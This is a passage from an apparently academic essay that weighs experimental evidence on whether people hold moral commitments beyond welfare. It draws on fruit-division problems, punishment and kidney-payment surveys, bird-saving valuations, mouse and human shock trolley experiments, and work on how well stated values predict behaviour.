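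No purely welfare-based rule can produce this shift. If a man receives x grapefruit and y avocados, the benefit is 100x for Jones and 50x + 50y for Smith in both versions. A welfare-based rule divides the fruit using only these formulas and the amount of fruit available, so it must give the same division in both versions. This holds for utilitarianism, which maximises the total benefit, and for maximin, which maximises the benefit of whoever benefits least. Yaari and Bar-Hillel checked nine rules, including several models of bargaining, and each gave the same division for needs as for tastes.

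Other respondents read versions in which Smith gets less from each fruit, which makes equality more expensive:

| Smith's benefit per fruit | Largest possible total | Total if the men benefit equally | Chose equal benefit, needs | Chose equal benefit, tastes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,800 | 1,600 | 82% | 28% |
| 20 | 1,440 | 800 | 82% | 6% |
| 9.1 | 1,309 | 400 | 38% | not asked |

When Smith's figure was 20, 82% were still willing to give up 44% of the vitamin the men could have got to keep them equal. When it was 9.1, equality would have meant giving up 69%, and most of the 52 respondents chose something else. So people put a high value on meeting needs equally, but there was a limit to how much of the vitamin they would give up for it.

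A defender of welfare-based rules can reply that milligrammes and cents don't measure welfare equally well. Respondents were told that more of the vitamin was always better, but not that every milligramme did the same good. A man may fall ill for lack of a vitamin, but not for lack of a fruit he likes. His first few hundred milligrammes of the vitamin probably do more for him than the next few hundred, so equal amounts might produce the most health in total.

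Another of Yaari and Bar-Hillel's problems partly answers this reply. Jones again needs vitamin F, which only the grapefruit contain, but to use each milligramme of it he also needs half a milligramme of vitamin G, which only the avocados contain. Smith needs only vitamin G. The possible pairs of benefits are the same as in the original needs version, so diminishing returns should again favour 800 milligrammes each. But only 37% of 110 people chose that split, while 38% gave Jones 1,200 and Smith 600. The second split results if Jones takes all the grapefruit, which Smith can't use, and the men divide the avocados equally. Many people may therefore have been dividing fruit rather than welfare. This isn't conclusive, because 800 milligrammes of one vitamin may do more good than 800 of another.

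Most respondents were applicants to the Hebrew University, who found the question at the end of their entrance examination and had five minutes to answer it. They may have treated it as a puzzle with a correct solution. However, lecture audiences who volunteered in a relaxed setting gave similar answers.

Equal benefit helps Smith, so choosing it doesn't show a commitment that people would keep if nobody gained. The few respondents who halved both kinds of fruit come closer to showing one. They gave Jones six avocados that were useless to him but would have helped Smith. In the three needs versions, 8%, 4% and 17% of respondents did this. Unless they were careless, they cared about dividing the fruit equally even though this made nobody better off.

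### Punishing because it is deserved

People who believe in desert think that a wrongdoer should suffer in proportion to the wrong, whether or not that does any good. People who punish only for the sake of welfare want to prevent crimes. The two aims lead to different sentences when a crime is hard to detect. If half of all embezzlers get caught, a two-year sentence amounts to an expected punishment of one year. If only one in ten gets caught, the sentence has to be ten years to deter equally well.

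In *Why Do We Punish?*, Carlsmith, Darley and Robinson (2002) used this difference in three experiments with students at Princeton. In the first, 336 students read about a crime and rated from 1 to 7 how severe the punishment should be. The researchers varied how blameworthy the crime was, either by changing the crime itself (embezzlement or illegal dumping of toxic waste) or by changing what an embezzler did with the money (gave it to underpaid workers overseas or spent it on luxuries and gambling debts). Separately, they varied how hard the crime was to detect or how much publicity the sentence would get, since a sentence that nobody hears about can't deter anyone else.

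| | Less blameworthy | More blameworthy |
|---|---|---|
| Little reason to deter | 4.09 | 5.34 |
| Strong reason to deter | 4.17 | 5.46 |

Blame raised the average recommendation from several months in prison to slightly more than a year. The reasons to deter made almost no difference.

In the second experiment, 329 students correctly rated the hard-to-detect crime as harder to detect but ignored this when they set the sentence. The researchers then explained the desert and deterrence theories to 96 of them and asked for two more sentences, one from each point of view. The desert sentences averaged 3.7, close to the students' original 3.8, and the deterrence sentences averaged 4.8. When trying to deter, the students gave harsher sentences in general but did not add extra punishment for crimes that were hard to detect.

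In the third experiment, 351 students said that they supported both desert and deterrence. They also wanted an embezzler's company to spend more on preventing future crimes than on catching him. Yet how hard the crime was to detect affected neither the sentences they chose nor how much they wanted the company to spend on prevention. Carlsmith (2008), in *On Justifying Punishment*, later found a similar gap in nationally representative samples. People supported laws designed to deter when these were described in the abstract, but rejected the consequences of those laws.

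This is good evidence that deterrence doesn't determine the sentences people recommend, but weaker evidence that desert does. Carlsmith and colleagues treat the seriousness of a crime as irrelevant to deterrence, which seems wrong. Someone who cares only about preventing harm has more reason to deter the dumping of toxic waste than to deter embezzlement. The embezzler's motive is a better test because the company's loss is the same in each case, but it had a smaller effect, from 3.7 to 4.5.

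Respondents may have thought the gambler was more likely to steal again. But Darley, Carlsmith and Robinson had already varied the risk of reoffending in *Incapacitation and Just Deserts as Motives for Punishment* (2000) and found that it did not affect sentences, so a desire to keep dangerous people locked up probably doesn't explain the result either.

The experiments don't show how much welfare the students would give up for desert, because the students never learned how many crimes a longer sentence would prevent. Punishing people as they deserve may sacrifice little welfare. Robinson and Darley (2004) argue in *Does Criminal Law Deter?* that changing the law to increase deterrence is generally ineffective, partly because potential offenders often don't know what the law says. Students who suspected this could ignore detection rates without thinking anybody would suffer for it. Deserved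 punishment may also do some good. Carlsmith and colleagues themselves argue that people obey the law more willingly when they think it treats people justly.

They also mention a 1983 study by Ellsworth and Ross that counts against this kind of explanation. It found that people who defended the death penalty as a deterrent did not change their minds when they saw evidence that it doesn't deter. Deterrence was apparently not their real reason, though they may have had other welfare-related reasons, such as comfort for the victim's family.

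### Paying people for their kidneys

A survey about paying kidney donors was much clearer about what is lost by upholding a principle. US federal law forbids such payments, and several thousand patients die each year waiting for a kidney. Elias, Lacetera and Macis (2019), in *Paying for Kidneys?*, described one of eight payment systems to each of 2,666 American adults. The systems differed in who paid (a public agency or the patient), how much the donor received ($30,000 or $100,000), and the form of payment (cash or something like a tax credit).

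Each respondent compared the proposed system with the current one five times. The first time, the new system would produce 19,000 transplants a year, roughly the current number and about half of what patients need. The last time, it would produce 38,000 and meet the whole need. Average support rose from 57% to about 70%, but most individuals did not change their answers:

| Response as the number of transplants rose | Share of respondents |
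|---|---|
| Always in favour of payment | 46% |
| Always opposed | 21% |
| Opposed at first, then in favour | 18% |
| In favour at first, then opposed | 4.5% |
| No clear pattern | 11% |

Macis told Ercolano (2019) that the 18% were in effect saying they disliked compensating donors but would accept it if it saved many lives. Almost 40% of them switched at the first increase, while 15% switched only if the new system would meet the entire need.

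The group that always opposed payment may be less absolute than it looks. Elias and colleagues describe each choice with a simple formula:

U = P + r × Q

Here Q is the number of extra transplants, r is the value the respondent puts on each, and P is how much she likes or dislikes the system apart from its results. She supports the system if U is at least zero. Suppose r is 2 per thousand transplants. If P is −30, she supports it once there are 15,000 extra transplants. If P is −60, she supports it only at 30,000, but the survey stopped at 19,000, so it would count her as always opposed. The 21% therefore includes people who would support the system for a larger gain as well as people who would oppose it whatever the gain. Even so, they all turned down a system that would have doubled the number of transplants.

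The best welfare-based reason to oppose paying for kidneys is that payment might hurt somebody. A poor person may sell a kidney out of desperation and regret it. If patients have to pay, those who can't afford it may go without. Respondents clearly had this second worry. Support was about 15 percentage points lower when the patient paid, mainly because people thought this was unfair to patients. To offset that drop, a system would have had to meet a further 57% of the need, which is more than the whole range the survey covered. Neither the size of the payment nor the choice between cash and other benefits significantly affected support.

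Worries about welfare should be weakest when a public agency gives the donor $30,000 in non-cash benefits. Only 10% of respondents always opposed this system, compared with 30% when the patient had to provide $100,000 in such benefits. So perhaps half of the 21% objected to particular features of a system rather than to payment itself. The remaining 10% might still have feared for donors' health, since the survey described the risks of surgery.

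Elias and colleagues also tested whether people who opposed paying donors would give up money to avoid supporting it. They offered respondents an extra dollar for authorising the researchers to donate a dollar to a foundation that favours more compensation for donors. Of those who had always opposed payment, 21.4% accepted, compared with 42.9% of the others. This suggests that the opponents meant what they said, though refusing cost them only a dollar.

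### Paying to save birds

Economists use contingent valuation to put a price on things that nobody buys or sells, such as clean lakes. They describe a project that would protect the thing and ask people how much they would pay for it. One purpose is to measure existence value, the value people place on something's continuing to exist even if they never use or see it. Someone who would pay to preserve an Arctic island she will never visit gives it existence value. If she would not be doing this to benefit any people or animals, her valuation also reflects a non-welfare commitment.

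After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled about 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska in 1989, Exxon expected the authorities to use contingent valuation to claim damages, so it hired a team of economists to test the method. The team published its results in *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues, 1992). Kevin Boyle, a team member, later wrote that Exxon had not influenced the choice of topics, but that the researchers knew their findings might be used in court.

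Their best-known result concerned migratory waterfowl that die in ponds of waste oil in the central United States, though people often retell it as a story about seabirds. The researchers asked 1,205 people in two shopping malls what their household would pay, through higher prices, to cover the ponds with wire nets. The nets would save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds, depending on the version of the question.

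| Birds saved | Average payment | Median payment | Average payment per 1,000 birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | $80 | $25 | $40.00 |
| 20,000 | $78 | $25 | $3.90 |
| 200,000 | $88 | $25 | $0.44 |

The average payment was $80 to save 2,000 birds and $88 to save 200,000, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Economists call this scope insensitivity. It is a problem for using the payments as prices, because a court that multiplied them by the number of American households would award almost the same damages for 2,000 dead birds as for 200,000.

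Daniel Kahneman and Jack Knetsch argued in *Valuing Public Goods: The Purchase of Moral Satisfaction* (1992) that respondents are paying for the good feeling of contributing to a worthy cause, which a small project can provide as well as a large one. They had one group rate how much moral satisfaction various contributions would bring, and these ratings predicted which causes another group would pay most for. On this view, the $80 reflects the satisfaction of giving rather than the value respondents place on the birds.

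The economist Richard Carson replied in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*. He accepted that surveys can produce insensitive answers but denied that they generally do. The paper cites more than 30 scope tests that asked separate groups about different amounts of a good, although critics had claimed that hardly anyone apart from Exxon's researchers and Kahneman had run such tests.

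Critics also objected to how the waterfowl survey described the bird deaths. The economist Michael Hanemann pointed out in 1994 that the questionnaires gave the deaths both as numbers and as shares of the bird population. The shares were "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%", so a respondent who thought in percentages would have seen three small losses.

Even if people will pay more for a larger amount of a good, it is unclear how much more they should pay. Chapman, Bishop and colleagues (2016) were still debating what counts as an adequate response with Desvousges and two co-authors in *On the adequacy of scope test results*. New surveys haven't settled this. In *Diagnosing Insensitivity to Scope in Contingent Valuation*, Lopes and Kipperberg (2020) asked people what they would pay to prevent oil spills of four different sizes in Arctic Norway, and their basic analysis gave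 ambiguous results.

The well-known waterfowl survey provides only limited evidence of non-welfare commitments. Birds have welfare, so people may pay to save them out of concern for welfare alone. Some payments probably also reflected respondents' own use of the birds, since people who had hunted waterfowl offered more than others in all three versions of the survey. And several motives could lead people to offer amounts that don't rise with the number of birds. A respondent might pay for the warm glow of giving, or because she thinks everyone has a duty to contribute a fair share to such causes, whatever their size. Or she might have no settled value for the birds and name an amount that sounds like a reasonable donation.

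The analysis may even have dropped some of the people with the clearest principles. Desvousges and colleagues excluded 29% of the answers. Most of the excluded respondents had given no number, but more than a quarter had said $0 for reasons the researchers counted as a protest, such as that the oil companies should pay. Excluding these answers makes sense if the aim is to measure what people would pay, but someone who insists that polluters should bear the cost is stating a principle about responsibility, and the survey had no way to record how strongly they held it.

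### Choosing against one's own happiness

People also make choices about their own lives that they don't expect to make them happiest. Daniel Benjamin, Ori Heffetz, Miles Kimball and Alex Rees-Jones studied this in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier? What Do You Think You Would Choose?* (2012). In one scenario, respondents could take a job that paid $80,000 and let them sleep about 7.5 hours a night, or one that paid $140,000 but had unusual hours and let them sleep only about 6. They said which job they would choose and which would make them happier.

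People's answers about which option they would choose and which would make them happier agreed about 83% of the time across all the scenarios. At a given level of predicted happiness, people were more likely to choose an option they expected to give them a sense of purpose, control over their lives, social status or a happier family.

This is evidence against the view that people choose only to maximise their own happiness, but it shows little about non-welfare commitments. A happier family is a gain in other people's welfare, and purpose and control may be parts of the chooser's own welfare, as they are on many objective-list theories. People who choose the better-paid job despite the lost sleep may want more from their lives than happiness.

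In 1974, the philosopher Robert Nozick described an "experience machine" that could give you any experiences you like. While in it, you would believe they were real. Most people say they wouldn't plug in. Philosophers have often taken this as evidence that people value actually doing things, or being in touch with reality, and not just how life feels from the inside.

In *If You Like It, Does It Matter if It's Real?* (2010), Felipe De Brigard reversed the question by asking students to imagine learning that they had been in such a machine all along by mistake. They could leave, or stay in the life they knew and forget the conversation. If people mainly valued reality, most should choose to leave. But about half chose to stay when told only that their real life was different from the one they knew. Nearly nine in ten stayed when told that they were really prisoners in a maximum-security prison,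 and about half stayed when told that they were really multimillionaire artists living in Monaco.

The Monaco answers are hard to explain if people care only about pleasant experiences, since a rich artist presumably has plenty of them. De Brigard suggested that people are attached to the status quo, so they refuse to enter the machine from outside or leave it from inside. This weakens the usual argument from Nozick's example, because many refusals to plug in may reflect a reluctance to change lives. Some people may still value reality, however. About half the students were willing to give up the only life they knew for a real one they knew almost nothing about, and some who stayed may have been thinking of friends and family inside the machine.

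### Hidden harm, useful rules and warm glow

The fruit problem is the least vulnerable to the three confounds. The example is so artificial that it leaves little room for hidden victims, and respondents had no stake in the outcome that could give them much of a warm glow. They could still have been applying a rule that is useful in general, but the results give little support for this. Doctors can check a man's metabolism, but anybody can exaggerate his tastes, so rewarding strong tastes would encourage lying. That would be a reason to ignore tastes and halve the fruit, but only 9% to 12% of respondents did so in the tastes versions, and a larger share gave Jones all the grapefruit.

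The remaining concern is about why someone benefits and how benefits compare between people. This is enough to reject rules based only on amounts of welfare, if the numbers in the problem really measure welfare. It is not yet a commitment that people would keep if nobody gained, except perhaps among those who halved the fruit even though Smith lost by it.

The kidney survey shows most clearly how much welfare people would give up for another value, but worries about harms the survey didn't rule out could explain much of the opposition to paying donors. People may also support a ban because they think that selling kidneys would end unpaid donations or damage trust in doctors, and those are also concerns about welfare. A better survey would ask respondents to assume that paid donors stay as healthy as unpaid ones, that nobody sells out of need and that unpaid donations continue. Anyone who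 believed all this and still opposed payment would be giving up thousands of transplants a year for something other than welfare. On the current evidence, at most about one American in ten would do so.

The sentencing experiments are open to all three confounds. Students may have expected deserved sentences to encourage people to keep obeying the law, and the outrage that partly drove their recommendations suggests that punishing can be satisfying. Researchers could reduce the first problem by stating how many crimes each sentence would prevent, as Elias and colleagues did with the number of transplants.

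The waterfowl payments don't establish that people value nature apart from welfare, because nobody can tell how much of the $80 was for the birds and how much was for the warm glow of giving. The choices about one's own life don't establish a non-welfare commitment either, because purpose, status and contact with reality can all count as part of how well a person's life goes. Someone who gives up happiness for them may not be giving up any welfare.

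## What people say they would do and what they do

Most of the people who divided the fruit or sentenced the embezzler were answering on paper, and nothing happened to anyone as a result. A common complaint about such research is that people don't act the way they answer. This complaint runs together at least four comparisons. Suppose the owner of the forest fills in some surveys a year before the timber company makes its offer:

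- **Judgement and behaviour.** She says that felling the trees would be wrong. Does she have them felled?
- **Predicted and actual choice.** She says she would turn down $2 million. Does she turn it down when the company offers it?
- **General rating and behaviour.** She gives "caring for nature" the highest rating. Does the rating predict what she does with this forest?
- **Public and private answer.** She tells her neighbours that she would never sell. Does she say so on an anonymous form?

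A respondent can correctly predict what she will do and still act against her moral judgement. She does both if she says that selling would be wrong but that she would probably do it, and then sells.

How well survey answers match behavior also depends on whether researchers compare averages or individuals. Suppose 70 of 100 owners say they would refuse an offer, and 70 do refuse, so the averages match exactly. The 70 who refuse could still include all 30 who had said they would sell, and only 40 of the 70 who had said they wouldn't. The survey would then be wrong about 60 of the 100 owners, which is worse than guessing each owner's decision with a coin flip.

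### One mouse or five

Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, turned the switch case into a choice that seemed to have real victims. In a laboratory, they showed students at Ghent University in Belgium, one at a time, two cages wired to an electroshock machine. One cage held five mice and the other held one. The experimenter said that the five mice would get a very painful but non-lethal shock when a 20-second timer ran out, unless the student pressed a button to send the shock to the single mouse instead. The machine never delivered a shock, but the students learned this only afterwards.

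Of the 192 students who faced this choice, 84% pressed the button. Another 83 students only read a description of the same situation, and 66% of them said they would press it. So people were more willing to harm one mouse to spare five when they thought the mice were really at risk. No student both predicted their choice about the mice and then made it, so the comparison is only between group averages.

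One or two weeks before coming to the laboratory, the 192 participants had rated how appropriate it would be to sacrifice someone in each of ten ordinary dilemmas about people. These ratings did not significantly predict who pressed the button (odds ratio 1.35, where 1 would mean no relationship; p = 0.41). Among the students who only read about the mice, the same ratings did predict the answer (odds ratio 2.14, p = 0.03). Psychologists have linked psychopathy, concern for others and a taste for effortful thinking to dilemma answers, but these traits did not predict the real choice either.

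Students who had approved more of sacrifices in the written dilemmas did, however, press the button faster, doubt their decision less and feel less uncomfortable. The dilemmas therefore seem to have measured something that still influenced the students in the laboratory, even if it didn't predict whether they pressed the button.

After the experiment, the students said they had been 55% sure, on average, that no shock would come. Only 12 had been certain, and excluding them did not change the results, but someone who suspects a trick isn't facing quite the choice the researchers intended.

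Bostyn and colleagues cite two virtual reality studies in which people saw the trolley coming and more often sacrificed one person to save several than they did in written versions of the dilemma. The mouse experiment found a difference in the same direction. Nobody gets hurt in a simulation either, so these studies can show how people respond to a more vivid dilemma but not to a real one.

### What the mouse experiment can support

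Several psychologists published objections in 2019. Evans and Brandt (2019) pointed out that finding a significant relationship in one group but not in another does not show that the groups differ significantly. They tested the difference directly, and it was not significant (p = 0.32).

Two of the original researchers, Bostyn and Roets, replied in *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?* (2019). They accepted the point about the comparison but said that the test, with only 83 people in the smaller group, would probably have missed a real difference. They maintained that the laboratory group was large enough for its own purpose. By their calculation, it had an 80% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 1.74 and at least a 97% chance of detecting one of 2.14.

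The experiment did not find that dilemma answers predict behaviour, but its result is too imprecise to rule this out. The published odds ratio of 1.35 and its test statistic of 0.83 imply a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.7 to 2.7. That range includes 1, which would mean no relationship, and also the 2.14 from the students who only read about the mice.

Plunkett and Greene (2019) thought that the measures did not match, because the students had rated the sacrifice and the refusal separately in each dilemma but had to choose between them in the laboratory. Plunkett and Greene therefore subtracted one rating from the other, and the difference came closer to predicting the choice, with an odds ratio of 1.56 (p = 0.077). Bostyn and Roets objected that subtraction discards information, since someone who finds both options acceptable gets the same score as someone who finds both appalling.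 They also noted that the original analysis already included both ratings. In either analysis, any relationship seems to be small.

Nobody asked the students whether redirecting the shock was right. The description ended with the question "Would you press the button?", and the ratings of appropriateness concerned other cases, most of which involved people and more hands-on harm. So the experiment compared predicted choices with actual ones, and a general rating with behaviour. It did not compare moral judgements about an act with whether people performed that act, although people often cite it as if it had.

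Plunkett and Greene also questioned whether dilemmas should predict anyone's behaviour. They compared the trolley cases to the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal. Psychologists can use the illusion to learn how vision works in nearly everyone, even though it doesn't predict who needs glasses. This is a good defence of using dilemmas to study how people think, but not of using them to learn what a particular person values, because that use depends on differences between people.

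### Real shocks to people

*Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* (2025), by Bostyn, Gouwy and colleagues, reports a later version with human targets. Across two studies, 794 participants each met three people who were working with the researchers and had agreed to receive painful but safe shocks. Two would get a shock unless the participant redirected it to the third. According to Bostyn, in *What a real-life ‘trolley problem’ reveals about morality*, to redirect the shock, participants had to walk up to that person, look them in the eye and press a button on their shoulder.

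The participants had answered hypothetical dilemmas two weeks earlier, and this time their answers did predict the choice. The paper calls the relationship moderate, while Bostyn's own summary for general readers calls it "only very modest". Neither the targets' gender nor how close participants had to stand to them made a significant difference.

Participants then watched the shocks and faced the same choice again with the same three people. About a third switched, mostly to spread the pain more evenly. Bostyn adds that a participant's first choice did not predict the second. Two thirds of people can still make the same choice twice if one option is popular in both rounds. For example, if a hypothetical 79% redirected the shock in each round and the rounds were unrelated, 33% would switch (2 × 0.79 × 0.21). The easy kidney pairs showed the same pattern.

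The second round is more interesting as evidence about fairness than as evidence of inconsistency. Counting shocks over both rounds gives four possible histories:

| First round | Second round | Shocks to each of the pair | Shocks to the third person | Total shocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redirect | Redirect | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Redirect | Leave | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Leave | Redirect | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Leave | Leave | 2 | 0 | 4 |

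Someone who redirects the shock in the first round and leaves it alone in the second causes one more shock than necessary so that everybody gets the same number. If all shocks are equally bad, she has given up some total welfare for an equal distribution. Because real people receive the shocks, her choice is harder to dismiss than a hypothetical one about grapefruit. Leaving the shock alone first and then redirecting it is ambiguous, because redirecting in the second round both makes the distribution more equal and reduces the total.

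The participants' reasons complicate this reading. Some thought that pain was easier to bear in company, so the third person, sitting alone, would suffer more than either of the other two. This is a concern about welfare that a count of shocks leaves out. A second shock to the same person might also hurt more than the first. Others didn't want to be responsible for choosing the victim and preferred to let fate decide, which sounds more like the general preference for inaction in the CNI model than a rule against harm.

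### Meals, money and somebody else's pain

With the mice, people made the sacrifice more often than the hypothetical answers suggested. Gold, Colman and Pulford (2014) found the opposite when participants could click a switch to save five children in a Ugandan orphanage from losing a meal, but make one other child lose a meal instead.

| Choice | Said they would | Did |
|---|---|---|
| Redirect a shock from five mice to one (Belgian students) | 66% | 84% |
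| Redirect the loss of a meal from five children to one (British participants) | 91% | 80% |
| Redirect the loss of a meal from five children to one (Chinese participants) | 73% | 49% |

Bostyn and Roets think the two experiments differ too much to contradict each other. The children would not have had these meals without the experiment, so even the child who lost one was no worse off than before. The loss also happened weeks later on another continent, while the mice were in the room. Nobody has yet shown which of these differences matters, so there is no general correction to apply, such as assuming that people are always more utilitarian in practice than they say.

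FeldmanHall and colleagues (2012) let participants give up money to spare another person from electric shocks. People said they would give up more than they did when the money and the shocks were real. Unlike the students with the mice, they had a selfish reason to depart from what they had said.

A 2015 experiment by the team that ran the Ugandan study is one of the few to compare moral judgement directly with behaviour. Some participants could save five children's meals by clicking a switch, and others could do it by dragging a photograph of one child into the path of the threat. As in the ordinary trolley cases, more people judged the act permissible with the switch than with the photograph, but the shares who did it did not differ significantly. Participants' judgements about whether the act was right were still related to what they did.

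### Answers from four or five years earlier

Dickinson (2026), in *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, gave a trolley dilemma with money to 301 people who had answered six hypothetical ones in an earlier study. Each participant began with a $1 bonus. They saw 15 pictures of a trolley heading for bags of money, each bag representing another participant's bonus. For each picture, they chose whether to pull a lever that sent the trolley down a sidetrack. One picture had five bags on the main track and one on the sidetrack. For each group, Dickinson randomly drew one scenario to count and one person to be the decider. The decider's choice in that scenario determined which of the others lost their dollar, and the decider's own dollar was safe.

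People who had always chosen the smaller loss in the hypothetical dilemmas were 13 percentage points more likely to do so throughout the new task (p = 0.003 on Dickinson's one-tailed test), which is impressive after four or five years. But the task included pictures in which one track was empty, so the right choice involved no loss. Anyone who got these wrong may not have been paying attention. When Dickinson looked only at the pictures with bags on both tracks, the difference fell to 7 points and was only marginally significant (p = 0.058).

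So the result may depend as much on how carefully people think as on their values. People who did well on a test of cognitive reflection, which uses questions with tempting wrong answers, were also more likely to choose the smaller loss throughout. Nearly nine in ten participants always chose it when there were bags on both tracks, which left few exceptions for any measure to predict. And a rule against killing doesn't obviously forbid costing a stranger a dollar, so someone who would never push the man off the footbridge could pull this lever without violating any principle.

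Taken together, the experiments suggest that dilemma answers are weakly connected to behaviour. The studies with people and money found this connection, and the one with mice neither found it nor ruled it out. I would not expect someone's answers about trolleys to be enough to predict what they will do in a laboratory, let alone in a real emergency.

### General ratings and everyday conduct

Value inventories are harder to compare with behaviour, since an item like "caring for nature" doesn't specify which acts to look at. In 2003, Anat Bardi and Shalom Schwartz compared people's ratings of ten values with reports of how often they did things that express each one. Some of the reports came from people who knew the respondents. Ratings of stimulation and tradition were strongly related to the matching behaviour. The relationship was moderate for hedonism, power, universalism and self-direction,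 and only marginal for security, conformity, achievement and benevolence.

Bardi and Schwartz suggest that social norms explain the difference. Most people, including those who don't value benevolence or conformity very highly, help their friends and keep the rules at work because others expect it. Nobody expects them to go parachuting, so those who do are mostly people who want excitement. If this is right, a value may correlate weakly with behavior because nearly everyone behaves the same way, whatever they value, so a low correlation doesn't show that people are insincere about that value.

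Surveys may predict behavior less well for moral values than for other values, because the values with the most social pressure behind them are often moral ones. For example, a survey may predict whether someone will take up climbing better than whether she will help a colleague.

Meta-analyses of related measures find modest correlations with behaviour. Balliet, Parks and Joireman (2009), cited by Evans and Brandt, combined 82 studies of social value orientation, a measure of how people like to divide money between themselves and someone else. It correlated at 0.30 with cooperation in experimental games. The correlation was 0.39 when participants weren't paid and 0.23 when they were, so part of the relationship seems to depend on no money being at stake. If half of all people cooperate, a correlation of 0.23 means that roughly six in ten of those who score above the median cooperate, compared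 with four in ten of those below it. In another meta-analysis, of 111 studies, Hertz and Krettenauer (2016) found a correlation of 0.22 between moral behaviour and how important people say being moral is to their identity.

Single acts are also hard to predict because many other things affect them. Random influences on one act lower its correlation with any value, as Spearman's formula implies, but they partly cancel out over many acts. In 1976, Russell Weigel and Lee Newman measured people's concern for the environment, then gave them chances over the following months to sign petitions, pick up litter and recycle. Concern correlated at about 0.3 with a typical single act and at about 0.6 with a score that combined all of them. An owner's rating for nature might therefore be a decent guide to how she generally behaves but a poor guide to whether she sells this forest when she is short of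 money.

### Making an answer count

Economists prefer answers to have real consequences. A payment rule is incentive-compatible if people do best by answering truthfully. The dice that set the price in the study of selling one's answers were meant to work this way. Dickinson's random draw has a similar purpose. Any of the 15 pictures might be the one that counts, so participants have a reason to treat each as real. The decider's own dollar doesn't depend on the choice, so nobody gains by pretending to be kinder or harsher than they are.

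When economists compare hypothetical payments with real ones, they usually find that people say they would pay more than they do, a pattern called hypothetical bias. Murphy and colleagues (2005) collected studies that had used the same method for both kinds of payment. The median ratio of hypothetical to real payments was 1.35, although it was much higher in some studies. We can't safely apply this ratio to the $80 that people offered to save waterfowl, which would reduce it to about $59, because the studies mostly concern things that researchers can sell or collect money for.

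Incentives improve the evidence about what people will choose, but not about why they choose it. Researchers also keep the stakes small for practical and ethical reasons. A person might keep her principles when a dollar is at stake but abandon them for a year's salary, or she might ignore them over a dollar but follow them when a life is at stake.

### Answers for an audience

People also adjust what they say to look good, which psychologists call social desirability bias. This probably affects answers to moral questions, since few people want to tell an interviewer that they would break a promise to a dying parent.

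One way to reduce it is randomised response, which the statistician Stanley Warner proposed in 1965. In a simple version, researchers ask forest owners, "Would you sell to a logging company if nobody found out?" Each owner tosses a coin in private. If it lands heads, she says yes whatever the truth is, and if it lands tails, she answers honestly. Nobody who hears a yes can tell what it means, but the researchers can still estimate the true share, p. Suppose that 70% say yes. Then

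0.70 = 0.50 + 0.50 × p

and p is 0.40. If only 25% of owners had said yes to an interviewer who asked them directly, the gap of 15 percentage points would be an estimate of how much people hide. (These numbers are invented.) The method protects individuals at a price, because it gives an estimate for the group and none for any one owner. It also works only if people trust it and follow the instructions.

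Social desirability may explain part of the gap between written and real dilemmas. Bostyn and colleagues suggest that some people reject sacrifices on paper to signal their virtue. People tend to trust those who refuse to sacrifice someone, so this is possible. But the experimenter stayed in the room while students decided about the mice, and it isn't obvious why they would care more about their reputation when filling in a questionnaire.

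A person may also be her own audience. In 2007, Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang published an experiment on what they called "moral wiggle room". One participant chose between two ways to divide money with an anonymous partner. Option A gave the chooser $6 and the partner $1, while option B gave them $5 each. About three quarters chose B, which looks like a commitment to fairness, or at least concern for the partner.

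In another version, choosers still got $6 from A and $5 from B, but they didn't know what their partner would get. The partner's payments were equally likely to be the same as before or reversed, in which case A was better for both people. Choosers could find out for free by clicking a button, but more than four in ten didn't. When the payments were the same as in the original version, fewer than four in ten choosers picked B.

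Anyone who chose B in the original version because she wanted a fair result had good reason to click. Dana and colleagues concluded that many people behave fairly because they don't want to appear unfair, to others or to themselves, and will use an excuse to act selfishly if one is available. The finding has held up fairly well. In a meta-analysis by Vu and colleagues (2023), 40% of participants in such experiments avoided information that was easy to get, and altruistic choices were about 16 percentage points less common than when participants were told the consequences.

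The forest's owner could also avoid learning what will happen to the land, by selling to a company that won't say what it plans to do with it and taking care not to ask.

She may still have a commitment. If she were indifferent to the trees, she would have no reason to avoid asking. Her avoidance suggests that she expects to feel obligated by the answer, which could hardly happen unless she accepted the value to some degree. In the experiment, though, some people may have declined to click simply because they didn't care or wanted to finish quickly. The results fit a mixture of people who are indifferent and people who hold a value but would rather not be reminded of it.

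### Insincerity, weakness or a different question

Suppose a forest's owner says that felling it would be wrong, then sells it for timber. The sale suggests that she may never have meant what she said, and for this reason economists have often treated choices as better evidence than statements. Results on moral wiggle room give this view some support, because they show people abandoning a principle when they have an excuse.

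Insincerity doesn't explain other results well. The students with the mice had nothing to gain from pressing the button, and they could have favoured either option in writing without any penalty. Insincerity also can't easily explain why those who disapproved of sacrifices on paper felt more doubt and discomfort in the laboratory, since they should have been as relaxed as everyone else if their answers had been for show.

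Alternatively, she meant what she said but was weak. She still thinks she did wrong, but she was in debt and the money was available. FeldmanHall and colleagues' participants might have been in this position, since sparing the other person cost them money. Weakness explains how someone can hold a value and still act against it, which fits Sen's distinction between what a person chooses and how she ranks the options morally. But weakness is also a convenient excuse. Someone who breaks every promise that is hard to keep, and never regrets it or tries to make amends, does not have firm principles. Weakness also doesn't explain the mouse experiment very well, because it is hard to say what tempted the students.

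The survey question may also have been about a different choice from the one she faced. It may have been about felling for profit, whereas she sold to pay for her cousin's treatment. Much of the evidence fits this explanation. The students rated whether killing a person was appropriate and then decided about mice. The participants in the human version answered questions about victims with no history, then chose between people they had just watched receive a shock. Białek and colleagues, whose commentary Bostyn and Roets also answer, add that most people never face such a dilemma but often judge others who do. A written verdict might therefore be a good measure of how someone judges others, even if it is a poor measure of how she would act.

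This explanation could be used to defend any survey against any result, because no description of a case is complete. Researchers can test it by adding the missing details to the written version. If people who read that the third person has already had a shock give the same answers as people in the laboratory, the original question left out details that mattered. If a gap remains, the missing details don't fully explain it. The experiment with the photographs suggests that some gap would remain, because people judged the two ways of redirecting the loss differently but acted on them at similar rates.

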